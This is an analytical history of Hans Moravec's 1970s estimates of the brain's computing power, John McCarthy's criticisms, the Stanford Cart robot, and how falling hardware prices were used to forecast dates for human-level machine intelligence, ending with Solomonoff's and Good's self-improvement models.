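The brain's advantage is then a factor of 40. Moravec acknowledged that much of the million-fold difference came from the way a general-purpose computer is organised. Most of its devices spend their time fetching, decoding and carrying out one instruction, and they can't all usefully switch independently. Rewiring them for each new task would release the extra power but take far longer than writing a program.

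His energy figures fit this explanation. He compared each system's energy use with the minimum physically needed to produce a bit at room temperature. The brain had about 10^-8 of perfect efficiency and the KA had 10^-18. A standard logic gate of the time had 10^-10, only a hundred times worse than a neuron, so most of the KA's disadvantage came from how its designers had arranged the gates and from their use of older parts that consumed more power.

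Carlsmith found a similar discrepancy in a modern processor, the V100. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks a billion times a second. Someone who did not know how it worked and counted one operation per transistor per tick would get 2 × 10^19 operations a second. It performs about 10^14 arithmetic operations a second, 200,000 times fewer. For the KA, the count of parts is about 120,000 times the corrected instruction figure. If a count of neurons overstated the brain's usable power by the same factor, the brain would have the usable power of about 40 KAs.

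Moravec rejected that conclusion because neurons formed efficient, clever assemblies in the circuits mapped so far. Researchers had tentative wiring diagrams for much of the brain of a large sea slug, the part of a locust's nervous system that controls flight, and the early stages of vertebrate vision. He argued that this efficiency was to be expected, since surplus neurons use energy and evolution would tend to remove them. The assumption that brains use neurons efficiently is probably the most important in the essay. The evidence for it came from small or specialised circuits, and Moravec extended it to a cortex whose wiring nobody had mapped.

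### Changing one input tenfold

Every input to the vision calculation is a multiplier, so a tenfold error in any of them changes the ratio tenfold. A tenfold error in the number of neurons or their switching rate has the same effect. Errors in the figures for the KA's instruction set or memory change the ratio much less, because those figures enter the calculation through a logarithm. The table starts from Moravec's figures and changes one input at a time, using the corrected 8.5 million bits a second for the KA.

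| Calculation and change | KA PDP-10s needed |
|---|---|
| Vision, before the allowance for skipped work | 1.6 million |
| 100 layers of operations instead of 1,000 | 160,000 |
| 100 images a second instead of 10 | 16 million |
| Compute power of the whole brain | 4.7 million |
| 4 billion neurons instead of 40 billion | 470,000 |
| Neurons able to change every 10 milliseconds instead of every 1 | 470,000 |
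| A KA with ten times the memory | 3.4 million |
| A KA ten times as fast | 770,000 |

If the KA were ten times as fast, the gap would shrink only sixfold, because the machine would run ten million instructions in the one second Moravec used for his correction, and the number of possible orderings grows faster than the number of instructions. Two tenfold errors in the same direction would change most of these ratios a hundredfold. The 1976 figures are therefore good evidence that a KA could not match the visual system by performing the same operations at the same speed, but much weaker evidence that the gap was a factor of a million, the figure Moravec used to argue that AI needed more processing power and to predict when that power would be affordable.

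### Later estimates

Moravec's later estimates no longer used compute power. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, began with the retina alone. A million fibres each report about ten results a second, and a vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such result:

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second

This is close to the computing power needed for a single layer in the 1976 calculation. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, so Moravec scaled up from the retina by a compromise factor of 10,000, which gives 10^13 instructions a second for the brain. In 2004 he recalled having scaled by neuron count, but that alone would have given 10^12.

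In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) kept the same figure for the retina but scaled it by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This choice alone raised his estimate for the brain tenfold from 1988, to 10^14 instructions a second. Carlsmith reported that Anders Sandberg, a researcher on brain emulation, thought differences in tissue made volumes a poor basis for comparison and preferred to count neurons. Moravec's estimate allows 1,000 instructions a second for each of 100 billion neurons. He thought this was probably too little to simulate a single neuron, but enough for an efficient program to imitate what a group of a thousand neurons does together.

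Merkle used almost the same method in *Brain limits* but assumed that the retina repeats its computations 100 times a second, which made his estimate of the retina's computing power ten times Moravec's. Merkle then scaled this estimate up to the whole brain by neuron count, using a factor of 100 to 10,000, and got 10^12 to 10^14 operations a second.

Neuroscientists have since found that the retina does more than Moravec allowed for, such as anticipating motion and signalling when something expected fails to appear. Carlsmith calculated that recent neural networks for predicting the retina's output need 10^7 to 10^8 arithmetic operations a second for each optic nerve fibre, compared with Moravec's 1,000. But predicting the exact signals of living cells is a different task from finding edges, and Carlsmith gave these figures little weight.

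His own estimate rests mainly on signals through synapses and on simplified models of neurons. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 arithmetic operations a second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and he considered anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts his 10^15 figure as a benchmark, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17.

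| Estimate | Basis | Whole brain, per second | KA PDP-10s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | 40 billion neurons as switches | 40 × 10^12 bits | 4.7 million |
| Moravec, 1988 | retina × 10,000 | 10^13 instructions | 10 million |
| Moravec, 1998 | retina × 100,000 | 10^14 instructions | 100 million |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | synapses and model neurons | 10^15 arithmetic operations | 1 billion |

The last column counts one instruction as one arithmetic operation and assumes the KA performs a million per second. By this rough comparison, the later estimates make the gap larger than Moravec's figure of a million. However, Carlsmith's figure is for computing power that is probably enough, and a more efficient program might need much less.

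## Moravec's case for power before theory, and McCarthy's reply

Researchers could respond to a million-fold gap between computers and brains by pressing for bigger machines or by looking for programs that need less computing. In his 1976 essay, Moravec argued for getting the power first and letting theory follow. McCarthy wrote a page of comments on the essay in May of that year. They agreed about more than the tone of the comments suggests, and they differed most over what AI researchers already knew how to do.

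### Evolution, flight and brute force

Moravec began with animal evolution, inferring that intelligence might be easier to build than people assumed because it had appeared more than once. Vertebrates and molluscs both descend from something like a hydra, a double layer of cells with a primitive net of nerves, and both lines later produced animals with large brains and eyes that form images. Moravec described a film in which an octopus probes a corked fishbowl with a lobster inside, retreats to its lair several times, then grips the bowl with three arms, pulls the cork with another and eats the lobster. Birds took a third route, in which kinds of learning that depend on the cerebral cortex in mammals depend on different parts of the forebrain.

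Moravec's examples support a narrower conclusion than he drew. The common ancestor already had nerve cells, so the separate lines only show what evolution can do once it has them. Several lines can solve the kinds of problems an octopus can, but only one has produced science. The birds also fit badly with his claim, in the same essay, that all animals with near-human behaviour have about a hundred billion nerve cells. He rated some birds as equal to the highest mammals, although flight keeps their brains small. If crows do so well with such small brains, good design can make up for a lot of missing hardware.

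Moravec's next premise was that evolution and engineers both save time by designing in stages, which makes the result clumsier. The first intelligent machine would therefore probably need more computing power than intelligence requires. He accepted that a vastly smaller and more efficient equivalent of a human being was presumably possible, so he was not claiming that large hardware is necessary in principle.

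Moravec compared AI with early flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people managed it. He wrote that flying without enough power for the weight was "heartbreakingly difficult", citing the steam-powered aircraft of the American pioneer Samuel Langley and attempts at human-powered flight. With enough power, he wrote, even a shingle will fly. Once people had poor aeroplanes to experiment with, they could refine the theory of lift and turbulence, and within a few decades they had far surpassed the birds.

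The history of flight fits this account only in part. Langley's small steam-powered models did fly, in 1896. His full-size aircraft of 1903 had a petrol engine of about 52 horsepower and fell into the Potomac River. Nine days after its last failure, the Wright brothers flew with about 12 horsepower, following years of work with gliders and a wind tunnel. In August 1977, the human-powered Gossamer Condor flew a demanding figure-of-eight course on roughly a third of a horsepower. Its builders were able to try many designs because they could repair it quickly after a crash. Both successes support Moravec's belief in experiment better than they support his belief in power.

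Moravec then claimed that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems" and that existing computers were too slow to run them. He meant any method that relies on sheer quantity of computation, not only game-tree search. Unable to run such methods, researchers spent their time looking for ones that needed less computation, even where they had no evidence that any existed. He called this honourable but slow, like trying to design the best possible aeroplane from first principles.

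His last premise was that more computing power would help research itself. People could try out rival schemes that were impractical at the time, and the results would often suggest improvements. Compilers could use more computing power to produce efficient code, which would save programmers' time. Programs such as Macsyma could do more, which would help people develop theory. Each gain would improve the tools used to produce the next one. Moravec expected the early results to be "inefficient kludges", but he thought this route would lead to systems as clever as any that theorists might design, and sooner, because machines would do more of the work.

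### Which premises carry the conclusion

Moravec concluded that more computing power is the quickest way to machine intelligence. The evolution of intelligent animals gives some reason to think machine intelligence is achievable, and staged design gives a reason to expect the first success to be wasteful. Neither shows that a lack of power was holding researchers back, since they might have had plenty of power and no good ideas. The example of flight illustrates Moravec's conclusion but doesn't prove it.

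If brute-force methods for most problems were known, a large enough computer would be sufficient, and the only obstacle would be its cost. The argument from experiment requires less. Researchers need not know the answer in advance, but they must have many ideas worth testing and lose more time waiting for the computer than thinking. Moravec could have dropped the claim about brute force and kept his conclusion, but he would then have had little reason to believe that a million-fold increase in computing power was enough.

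Another of Moravec's arguments about the quickest route to human equivalence did not depend on brute force. Efficient programs take longer to write, so a programmer with a faster computer can stop at a simple, slow version and move on to the next problem. He thought high-level languages were probably the quickest route, provided that programmers could get enough computing power through them.

### McCarthy's comments

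McCarthy dated his reply 29 May 1976. The surviving essay is dated 12 May but cites a report from June, so he may have read an earlier draft. He generally doubted the essay's conclusions. He saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence, or even human-level vision, with a billion times the existing processing power, which was a thousand times the increase Moravec wanted. Nobody could test this in 1976, so McCarthy's doubt did not refute Moravec. Still, it was up to Moravec to name the program that a million PDP-10s would run, and he had not done so.

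McCarthy also thought that the computers of the time, if programmed well enough, could achieve human-level intelligence and "perhaps" human-level vision. He gave no argument for this in his comments. Moravec recalled in 2004 that McCarthy used to joke that the missing theory would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

McCarthy was right to hedge about vision. On Moravec's figures, the eye delivers a million pixels ten times a second, while a KA carries out a million instructions a second. Ten new pixels arrive for every instruction, so a program on a KA would have to ignore most of the picture or fall behind. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec later allowed that it can seem plausible for reasoning that hardware is sufficient and only ideas are missing, but he called this view "preposterous for sensing".

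McCarthy was unimpressed by the evidence from animals. He saw no reason for engineers to copy nerve cells just because animals have them, since evolution cannot reach every design that an engineer can. He added that he might have misunderstood Moravec, who might only have been comparing nerves with hormones. The surviving text does read that way. McCarthy also thought that evolution had spent most of its two billion years on very simple organisms. If so, brains took a much smaller share of the time, which if anything helps Moravec's case. McCarthy's other remarks on animals, such as his doubts about a battle of wits between sperm whales and giant squid, are not relevant to computers.

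McCarthy's sharpest comment was on the claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known. He wrote that he shared the essay's general optimism but that this claim was "simply false". To solve a problem by brute force, a programmer needs a way to generate the possible answers and a test that recognises a good one. The rules of chess supply both. Nobody in 1976 could write down a test for whether a program had understood a story, so there was no brute-force program for a faster computer to run. Even for vision, Moravec had calculated how much computing power a thousand layers of simple operations would need, but had specified only one typical operation.

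McCarthy rejected the claims that large hardware is necessary or sufficient for artificial intelligence. He nevertheless agreed that the fastest way to reach it might well involve making computers a million times as powerful, as Moravec wanted. Moravec's practical advice depended on this point.

### One picture in 160,000 seconds

McCarthy suggested a way to check the claim about brute force. On Moravec's figures of a thousand operations for each picture and 160 seconds for each operation, a KA could process one picture completely in:

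1,000 × 160 = 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours

McCarthy said the newer KL was five times as fast, which cuts the time to 32,000 seconds, or just under nine hours. He pointed out that Moravec had already used several times 160,000 seconds of computer time. If the method was known, Moravec could run it on a single picture and show that it worked.

Moravec's own allowance for skipped work, a factor of 16 after rounding, makes the test easier still. It would cut the time for one picture to 10,000 seconds on the KA and 2,000 seconds (a little over half an hour) on the KL. A million-pixel picture nearly filled the KA's main memory, but a program could keep part of its work on disk, which would slow it somewhat.

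This is a good argument against the claim that a brute-force solution to vision was known, because even a slow demonstration would have supported that claim, and Moravec had none. But the test does not show that the brain needs less computing than he had estimated, or that researchers could have found the missing operations on the machines they had.

Someone who does not yet know the right thousand operations has to run many wrong versions first. The table is based on 20 pictures per test, because Moravec often needed tens of pictures to judge a change. It is also based on 100 changes before the program works, with the whole computer available day and night.

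| Computer | One picture | Testing one change | Testing 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KA PDP-10 | 44 hours | 37 days | 10 years |
| KL PDP-10, at five times the KA | 8.9 hours | 7.4 days | 2 years |
| 100 times the KA | 27 minutes | 8.9 hours | 37 days |
| One million times the KA | 0.16 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 5 minutes |

A researcher could do the demonstration McCarthy asked for on a KA in a few nights, but could hardly do the research that leads up to it on the same machine, which is a serious gap in his test. But the table also counts against Moravec's insistence on a factor of a million. A machine a hundred times as fast as a KA, which physicists and chemists already had, would have cut ten years of testing to five weeks. The full million matters for a robot that must see as quickly as a person does. Someone trying out ideas gains little from more speed once the computer finishes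 before they have thought of the next change.

In March 1998, the economist Robin Hanson argued to Moravec that if AI had mainly been waiting for more powerful computers, a few researchers with very large machines should have done better than many with small ones (Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, 1998). Moravec replied that giving all the equipment to one per cent of the sites would have made each of them a hundred times as powerful, a gain of about seven years, but that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90 per cent. Even after that cut, each remaining site would have had ten times as much money as before. Moravec's answer therefore does not settle whether AI lacked computing power or people with good ideas.

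### The Stanford Cart

Moravec's own evidence came from a robot, the Stanford Cart, which he described in his doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980). Stanford's mechanical engineers had built the Cart, a vehicle the size of a card table, in the early 1960s to study how someone on Earth might steer a rover on the Moon. Its only sensor was a television camera, which sent pictures by radio to the laboratory's computer. The computer turned them into arrays of about 256 by 256 pixels and sent back commands for the motors. It received no readings of how far the Cart had rolled or which way its wheels were pointing.

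At each stop the camera slid along a track half a metre long and took nine pictures. The program picked out about 30 distinctive spots in the middle picture, such as corners, and looked for them in the other eight. Nearby objects shift more between pictures than distant ones do, so the program could calculate how far away each spot was. It then planned a path that kept well clear of all the spots, drove the Cart about a metre and took nine more pictures. It found some of the old spots in the new pictures and used them to calculate how far the Cart had actually moved.

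On a lightly loaded KL, each of these steps took 10 to 15 minutes, so the Cart covered three to five metres an hour. An interesting course took three to five hours. Moravec could get a lightly loaded computer only on some nights between 2 and 6 a.m. and on some weekend mornings. The video system's battery lasted five hours at most. The complete system was ready two weeks before the laboratory moved to another building. He spent the first week fixing bugs and the second on test runs.

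The three main runs were each about 20 metres long. In the first, indoors, the Cart went round a chair, a cardboard polyhedron and a cardboard tree before a cluttered wall held it up. In the second, it got round one row of obstacles and was lining up for a narrow gap in the next when Moravec had to stop because the battery was running down and the computer was getting busy. In the third, outdoors, the program lost track of the Cart's position, and after Moravec restarted it the Cart drove into a cardboard polyhedron. He also abandoned two other indoor attempts when the program failed to detect a cardboard tree. The program always detected chairs, but plain white cardboard gave it few spots to track.

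McCarthy (1980) wrote in a reference letter that computer scientists had been trying to do this for almost 20 years, and that Moravec's program was the first to succeed with ordinary objects as obstacles.

Lack of speed clearly hurt the Cart. Outdoors, the program ran so slowly that shadows moved by up to half a metre between stops, and it tracked their edges as if they were fixed objects. Moravec also had too little time to test. After the runs, he found that the program did not use its prediction of the Cart's position when it selected which spots to rely on. Correcting this removed almost all the position errors when he reran the program on the saved outdoor pictures. He thought the fault might count as a trivial bug. If a run had taken ten minutes instead of five hours, he would very likely have found it before the laboratory moved.

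But the correction needed hardly any extra computing, and other parts of the program also owed their success to ideas. To find a small patch of one picture in another, Moravec first compared coarse versions of the two pictures, then searched only the best area in finer detail. This took about 150 times fewer comparisons than trying every position, and it was more accurate, because the exhaustive search often matched a patch to something unrelated. Another idea, the sliding camera, came to him while he watched pet lizards sway their heads before pouncing on flies. An earlier method had got its different views from the Cart's own movement, which it miscalculated 10 to 20 per cent of the time. The sliding camera worked better, but it required the computer to process nine pictures at every stop.

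Some of the delay came from a broken television transmitter rather than from computers. Moravec spent nine months trying to repair or replace it. A commercial transmitter cost $4,000, ten times as much as the laboratory had ever spent on hardware for the Cart.

Moravec estimated that a better device for capturing pictures, a fast processor for arrays of numbers, more memory and tidier code might together make the program five times faster. He thought this would give him considerable room for new experiments, and that faster machines could come later. Like the table above, his estimate suggests that much less than a millionfold increase would have helped researchers a great deal.

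### The versions of 1977 and 1978

In the September 1977 version, Moravec kept the sentence about known brute-force solutions, although McCarthy had told him it was false. But he became more cautious about timing. In 1976, the existence of intelligent animals had made him confident that people could achieve the same "in short order". He now expected it to take about as long as other technological accomplishments.

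He also stated the premise that connects evolution with engineering. He wrote that nobody should expect to find a device in nature if it is too difficult for human technology to build, and that anything that has evolved cannot be impossibly difficult to design. The living cell is a counterexample to the first claim, since nobody in 1977 could build one. The second claim may be true, but it rules out very little, because a possible task can still take centuries.

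Moravec's best addition to the argument was his experience with the Cart. Many ways to improve it needed very little new programming but more computing power than he had. One was to take pictures much more often than every two feet, which he thought was almost certain to help. This example is more persuasive than the analogy with flight because it is a specific experiment that he wanted to do but lacked the computing power for.

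In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec repeated the passages on flight, brute force and the Cart for a wider audience. He cut most of the technical design for connecting processors and left out an attack on his colleagues' attitude to engineering. He replaced them with a long discussion of what might happen after machines matched people, including the transfer of human minds to computers.

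Moravec (1978) changed the argument itself in another article, *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, which he finished after August of that year. He no longer used flight or the known brute-force solutions as arguments. He wrote that a computer needs the right programs as well as power, that people disagreed about how long these programs would take to write, and that researchers could not do many critical experiments because their computers were too small and slow. This position is easier to defend than the 1976 version and close to what McCarthy had been willing to grant.

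Moravec now used the pace of evolution to judge how difficult the programs would be. He counted 300 million years from the first nerve cell to the worm, another 300 million to simple vertebrates, and another 300 million to people. He matched these stages with electronic switching in 1920, computers in 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" in 1980, and concluded that truly smart machines ought to arrive by 2010. The parallel is weak because Moravec chose the milestones himself and gave no reason why 300 million years of evolution should correspond to 30 years of engineering.

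McCarthy did not dispute that computers would keep getting faster. He reviewed the manuscript of *Mind Children* for Harvard University Press and recommended publication. In his notes, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he called the projections of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate".

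## From falling hardware prices to dates for machine intelligence

The projections of computer power that McCarthy found dull turn an estimate of the brain's capacity into a date. Besides the capacity, a forecaster needs the present price of computing, the sum that somebody will pay for one machine, and the halving time, which is the number of years the price of a given amount of computing takes to fall by half. Multiplying the capacity by the price of each unit gives the cost of brain equivalence today. Then:

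years to wait = halving time × log2(cost today ÷ budget)

### One example at three rates

In 1976 Moravec priced a small computer called the LSI-11 at under $500 in large quantities. He thought another $500 of memory would make it a respectable machine, only somewhat less powerful than a KA PDP-10. A million of these machines, he estimated, would give human equivalence, and they would cost a billion dollars. To bring that down to a million dollars, the price had to fall a thousandfold, or halve about ten times.

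Moravec believed prices had been falling tenfold every five years, a halving time of 1.5 years. He expected them to fall a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that, so that a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million such machines by about 1986. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed a halving time of about four years. The table applies all three rates to Moravec's starting price.

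| Assumed rate | Average halving time | Thousandfold fall | Date | Date if the brain needs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's forecast | 1 year | 10 years | 1986 | 1991 |
| Moravec's historical rate | 1.5 years | 15 years | 1991 | 1996 |
| Solomonoff's rate | 4 years | 40 years | 2016 | 2029 |

At Moravec's historical rate, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by five years. Switching to Solomonoff's rate delays it by 25 years. The brain estimate would have to be 100,000 times too low to cause the same delay at Moravec's rate. The choice of halving time therefore matters more than moderate errors in the brain estimate, although those errors matter more when prices fall slowly.

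### Where the two halving times came from

Moravec's chart of component prices began with a $100 transistor in 1951. Transistors cost $10 in 1957, $1 in 1960 and eight cents in 1965, by which time they were parts of integrated circuits. By 1976 the price was a twentieth of a cent. The price had fallen 200,000-fold in 25 years, or tenfold every 4.7 years, which supports his historical rate.

It gives much less support to the hundredfold fall he expected by 1981. Moravec argued that prices drop faster once they are low enough to open a mass market, as had happened with transistor radios and was happening with pocket calculators. Manufacturers were starting to put microcomputers into stoves, washing machines and sewing machines, and he expected this market to be even larger. But by his own figures, a four-function calculator fell from $200 in 1970 to $5 in 1976, a fortyfold drop in six years,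 and nothing he priced had become a hundred times cheaper in five years.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain would cost ten million dollars in 1985. He did not explain how he arrived at this figure. At his rate of halving every four years, the price would fall to about $310,000 in 2005, which matches his "several hundred thousand dollars", and to just under $10,000 in 2025. In an afterthought he wrote that the ten million might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10. At the same halving rate, that would delay any given price by 6 to 13 years.

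He called four years the present rate of progress but acknowledged that little guaranteed it. Prices had kept falling only because of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He foresaw several more, enough to cut prices by a few further factors of ten. He wrote that expecting progress beyond that rested only on "a faith based on performance of the past".

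Moravec's and Solomonoff's estimates of what brain-equivalent hardware costs are more consistent with each other than their estimates of how fast hardware prices fall. Moravec put the cost at a billion dollars in 1976, and Solomonoff put it at ten million in 1985. Together these figures imply a hundredfold fall in nine years, or a halving every 1.4 years. If the cost had halved every four years, the same fall would have taken until 2003.

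### Measured prices

The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006. He calculated the inflation-adjusted cost of a standard amount of computation on each device and fitted a separate trend to each decade. One of the formulas he used to rate old machines was Moravec's, so his series is not wholly independent of Moravec's work.

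Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the work to 2022, using the prices of processor chips instead of whole computers. They separated general-purpose processors from graphics processors, which do many simple calculations at once and are now heavily used by AI researchers. Since 2023, Epoch AI, a research group, has tracked what buyers of AI chips got for their money. The table gives all these rates as halving times.

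| Source and period | Halving time, years | Years for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 1945–55 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Nordhaus, 1955–65 | 1.6 | 16 |
| Nordhaus, 1965–75 | 1.9 | 19 |
| Nordhaus, 1975–85 | 3.2 | 32 |
| Nordhaus, 1985–95 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Nordhaus, 1995–2006 | 1.1 | 11 |
| Coyle and Hampton, general-purpose processors, 2005–15 | 3.4 | 33 |
| Coyle and Hampton, general-purpose processors, 2015–22 | 21 | 210 |
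| Coyle and Hampton, graphics processors, 2006–15 | 2.1 | 21 |
| Coyle and Hampton, graphics processors, 2015–22 | 3.7 | 37 |
| Epoch AI, AI chips, 2023–25 | 1.7 | 17 |

Moravec's historical rate was about right for the 20 years after the war and slightly too fast for the ten years before he wrote. He then predicted a sharp acceleration, with computing becoming a thousand times cheaper in a decade, at the start of the slowest decade in Nordhaus's series. By Nordhaus's figures, computing became about 15 times cheaper between 1976 and 1986. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown.

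Solomonoff made the opposite mistake. He assumed that prices would halve every four years, which was close to the rate of the decade just ended, but they began to fall much faster in the year he published. Nordhaus's trends imply a fall of about 700,000-fold between 1985 and 2005, while Solomonoff had allowed for 32-fold. Nordhaus's figure is probably too high, since two academic studies he cites of personal computers in the 1990s found halving times nearer two years. At that pace, prices would have fallen somewhat more than a thousandfold in 20 years, still far more than Solomonoff allowed for. The official American price index for computers did halve about every four years between 1990 and 2004, but it tracks the prices of a computer's components and features, not the cost of computation.

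General-purpose processors have since almost stopped getting cheaper, at least by the average of Coyle and Hampton's four speed tests. One of the four lowers that average heavily because it shows costs rising after 2015. Among the other three, the fastest decline is a halving about every six years. Specialised chips have done better, though unevenly. Epoch AI found almost no gain in performance per dollar until mid-2024, then a rough doubling when a new generation went on sale, so a forecast extrapolated from the first 18 months of that series would have been as wrong as Moravec's and Solomonoff's were.

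### The thousand-dollar machine of 1976

Moravec's forecast failed only partly because he assumed the wrong rate of price decline. According to Nordhaus's trends, the price of computing fell a thousandfold between 1976 and about 1992, as faster declines after 1985 made up for slower ones before. If Moravec had started from a realistic price, a million dollars should have bought a million KAs by about 1992.

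Hardware fell far short of Moravec's forecast, which implied that a machine roughly as powerful as a KA would cost about a dollar in 1986. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec recalled that a typical workstation of the mid-1980s, the Sun-3, cost about $10,000 and ran at about 1 MIPS. At that price, a million dollars bought about 100 MIPS. The price of 1 MIPS reached $1,000 in 1990, in a cheap personal computer, 14 years after Moravec had described a thousand-dollar machine nearly as powerful as a KA.

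The comparison is a little unfair, since a workstation comes with a screen and a disk, while Moravec was pricing bare processors and memory in bulk. But the LSI-11 he priced had only 36K words of 16 bits, a sixteenth of the KA's memory. Memory chips cost a tenth of a cent per bit on his own chart, so matching the KA's 9.4 million bits would have cost about $9,400, and the machine would have cost nearly ten times what he allowed. He also left out the network to join a million machines, which he expected to cost about as much as the machines.

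In 2004 Moravec described a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech, which cost about six million dollars and performed more than ten trillion operations a second. A million dollars' worth of the cluster equaled about 1.7 million KAs, so the forecast for 1986 had come true about 18 years late.

### How Moravec moved the date

In 1978 Moravec still thought the gap could close in ten years. He recalled in 2004 that the ten-year plan had required an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme and a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s it was clear that nobody would pay for this. He then thought that an effort like the nuclear weapons laboratories' could produce a powerful enough supercomputer in about 20 years. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he described as implausible his early request for billions of dollars to produce possibly one humanlike machine.

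In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec asked instead when an ordinary buyer could afford the hardware. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he gave a looser date based on a thousandfold gain every 20 years, and in 1998 he lowered the acceptable price again. *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* (Grace, 2015) reports one further revision, from 2009, when Moravec thought price reductions had slowed.

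| Forecast | Operations a second | Price of the machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 10^12 | $1 million | about 1986 |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | a supercomputer | late 1990s |
| 1988 | 10^13 | $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1991 | 10^13 | not given | before 2041 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 | 2020s |
| 2009 | 10^14 | a home computer | 2029 to 2039 |

Moravec's date moved by about 40 years between his 1976 and 1998 forecasts, mainly because he raised his estimate of the brain's capacity a hundredfold and cut the budget a thousandfold. At his historical rate of tenfold every five years, those two changes add 25 years. Prices were also disappointing, but giving up the expected burst of cheap microprocessors adds only five more.

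He had good reason to cut the budget. Moravec estimated that AI researchers had used ten-million-dollar computers in the mid-1960s, million-dollar ones in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations a few years later. Spending per machine fell as fast as the price of computing, so the power available to one AI program stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. The formula treats the budget as fixed, but if the budget halves whenever the price does, the wait never gets shorter.

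It is less clear whether he needed to go as low as $1,000. He argued that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available. Grace objected that a machine able to replace a $50-an-hour worker for three years is worth about a million dollars, and that a $1,000 machine would cost only 16 cents an hour. Using her threshold makes the date a little over a decade earlier.

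The 1998 forecast has held up well on hardware. At the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations a second, counting one calculation on 16-bit numbers as 16 bit-operations. At that price, chips capable of Moravec's 10^14 operations a second would cost about $1,100, if one 16-bit calculation is worth one of his instructions. This estimate excludes the rest of the computer and assumes the chips run at peak speed, which real programs don't reach.

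Carlsmith's estimate for the brain, 10^15 operations a second, comes to about $11,000 on the same basis. Solomonoff's halving time gives almost exactly the same price for 2025, but only because two large errors cancelled out. At Sun-3 prices, 10^15 operations a second would have cost ten trillion dollars in 1985, a million times Solomonoff's figure. He expected large parallel machines to be cheaper than this, but probably not a million times cheaper.

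### Dates for hardware and dates for programs

All of these calculations estimate when somebody will be able to afford a computer as powerful as the brain. The implications for machine intelligence depend on which claim about hardware is true. If such a computer is necessary, machine intelligence cannot arrive before that date. If it is sufficient, machine intelligence should arrive soon afterwards. If powerful hardware is only the quickest route, the date has no special significance, because researchers benefit from every fall in price before and after it.

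Grace's prices can be used to test the claim that hardware is sufficient. She calculated that by 2015 renting Moravec's 10^14 instructions a second would cost about $3 an hour, much less than hiring most skilled people. No machine of 2015 could do a skilled person's job in general, so either Moravec's estimate was too low or the hardware was not enough by itself. Grace drew attention to the first possibility by pricing estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a brain in detail, which ran from $100,000 to a trillion dollars an hour. If prices fell tenfold every four years, as she assumed, the cost would drop to $100 an hour between 2027 and 2055, depending on the estimate. The brain estimates differ by a factor of ten million, so here they affect the date more than the rate of price decline does. But copying a brain in detail is probably a wasteful way to match what it does, so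 the high estimates are poor evidence that Moravec's was too low.

The price of a machine that runs a finished program also excludes the cost of producing the program. In 1998 Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots' programs on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those inside the robots and then copy the results. At his historical rate, a computer that powerful would fall to a given price 15 years after the robot's own computer did.

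Solomonoff separated the two kinds of date more carefully than Moravec did in 1976. He thought the critical bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which he expected in 2 to 25 years, though he considered anything from 1 to 50 possible. Machines that could improve themselves and read English might follow in another five or ten years, and a machine with human problem-solving ability in several fields a few years after that. His 2-to-25-year estimate therefore puts that last machine between the mid-1990s and the early 2020s. By his figures, the hardware would cost nearly $2 million at the start of that period and about $14,000 at the end, so a government or a large company could have afforded it throughout. The falling price mattered to him mainly because it determined how many copies people could build after the first machine.

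## Solomonoff's infinity-point model

Solomonoff expected the copies to work as computer scientists. They would make computing cheaper, people could then afford more copies, and the larger workforce would bring the price down faster. His 1985 paper put this loop into two equations, in which the workforce becomes infinite after a finite number of years, at what he called the infinity point.

### Good, von Foerster and Vinge

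Good had described a similar loop, the "intelligence explosion", in 1965. He counted machine design among the intellectual activities at which an ultraintelligent machine would surpass people. A critic had said on television that nobody needed a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical but thought doubling its cost would probably make it ultraintelligent.

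Good gave no equations, and his argument leaves open whether the improvements would stay large. If each new design gained half as much as the one before, the gains would be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and their total would never exceed twice the first gain. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on the premise Good needed, which is that a given increase in a designer's intelligence must produce an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design.

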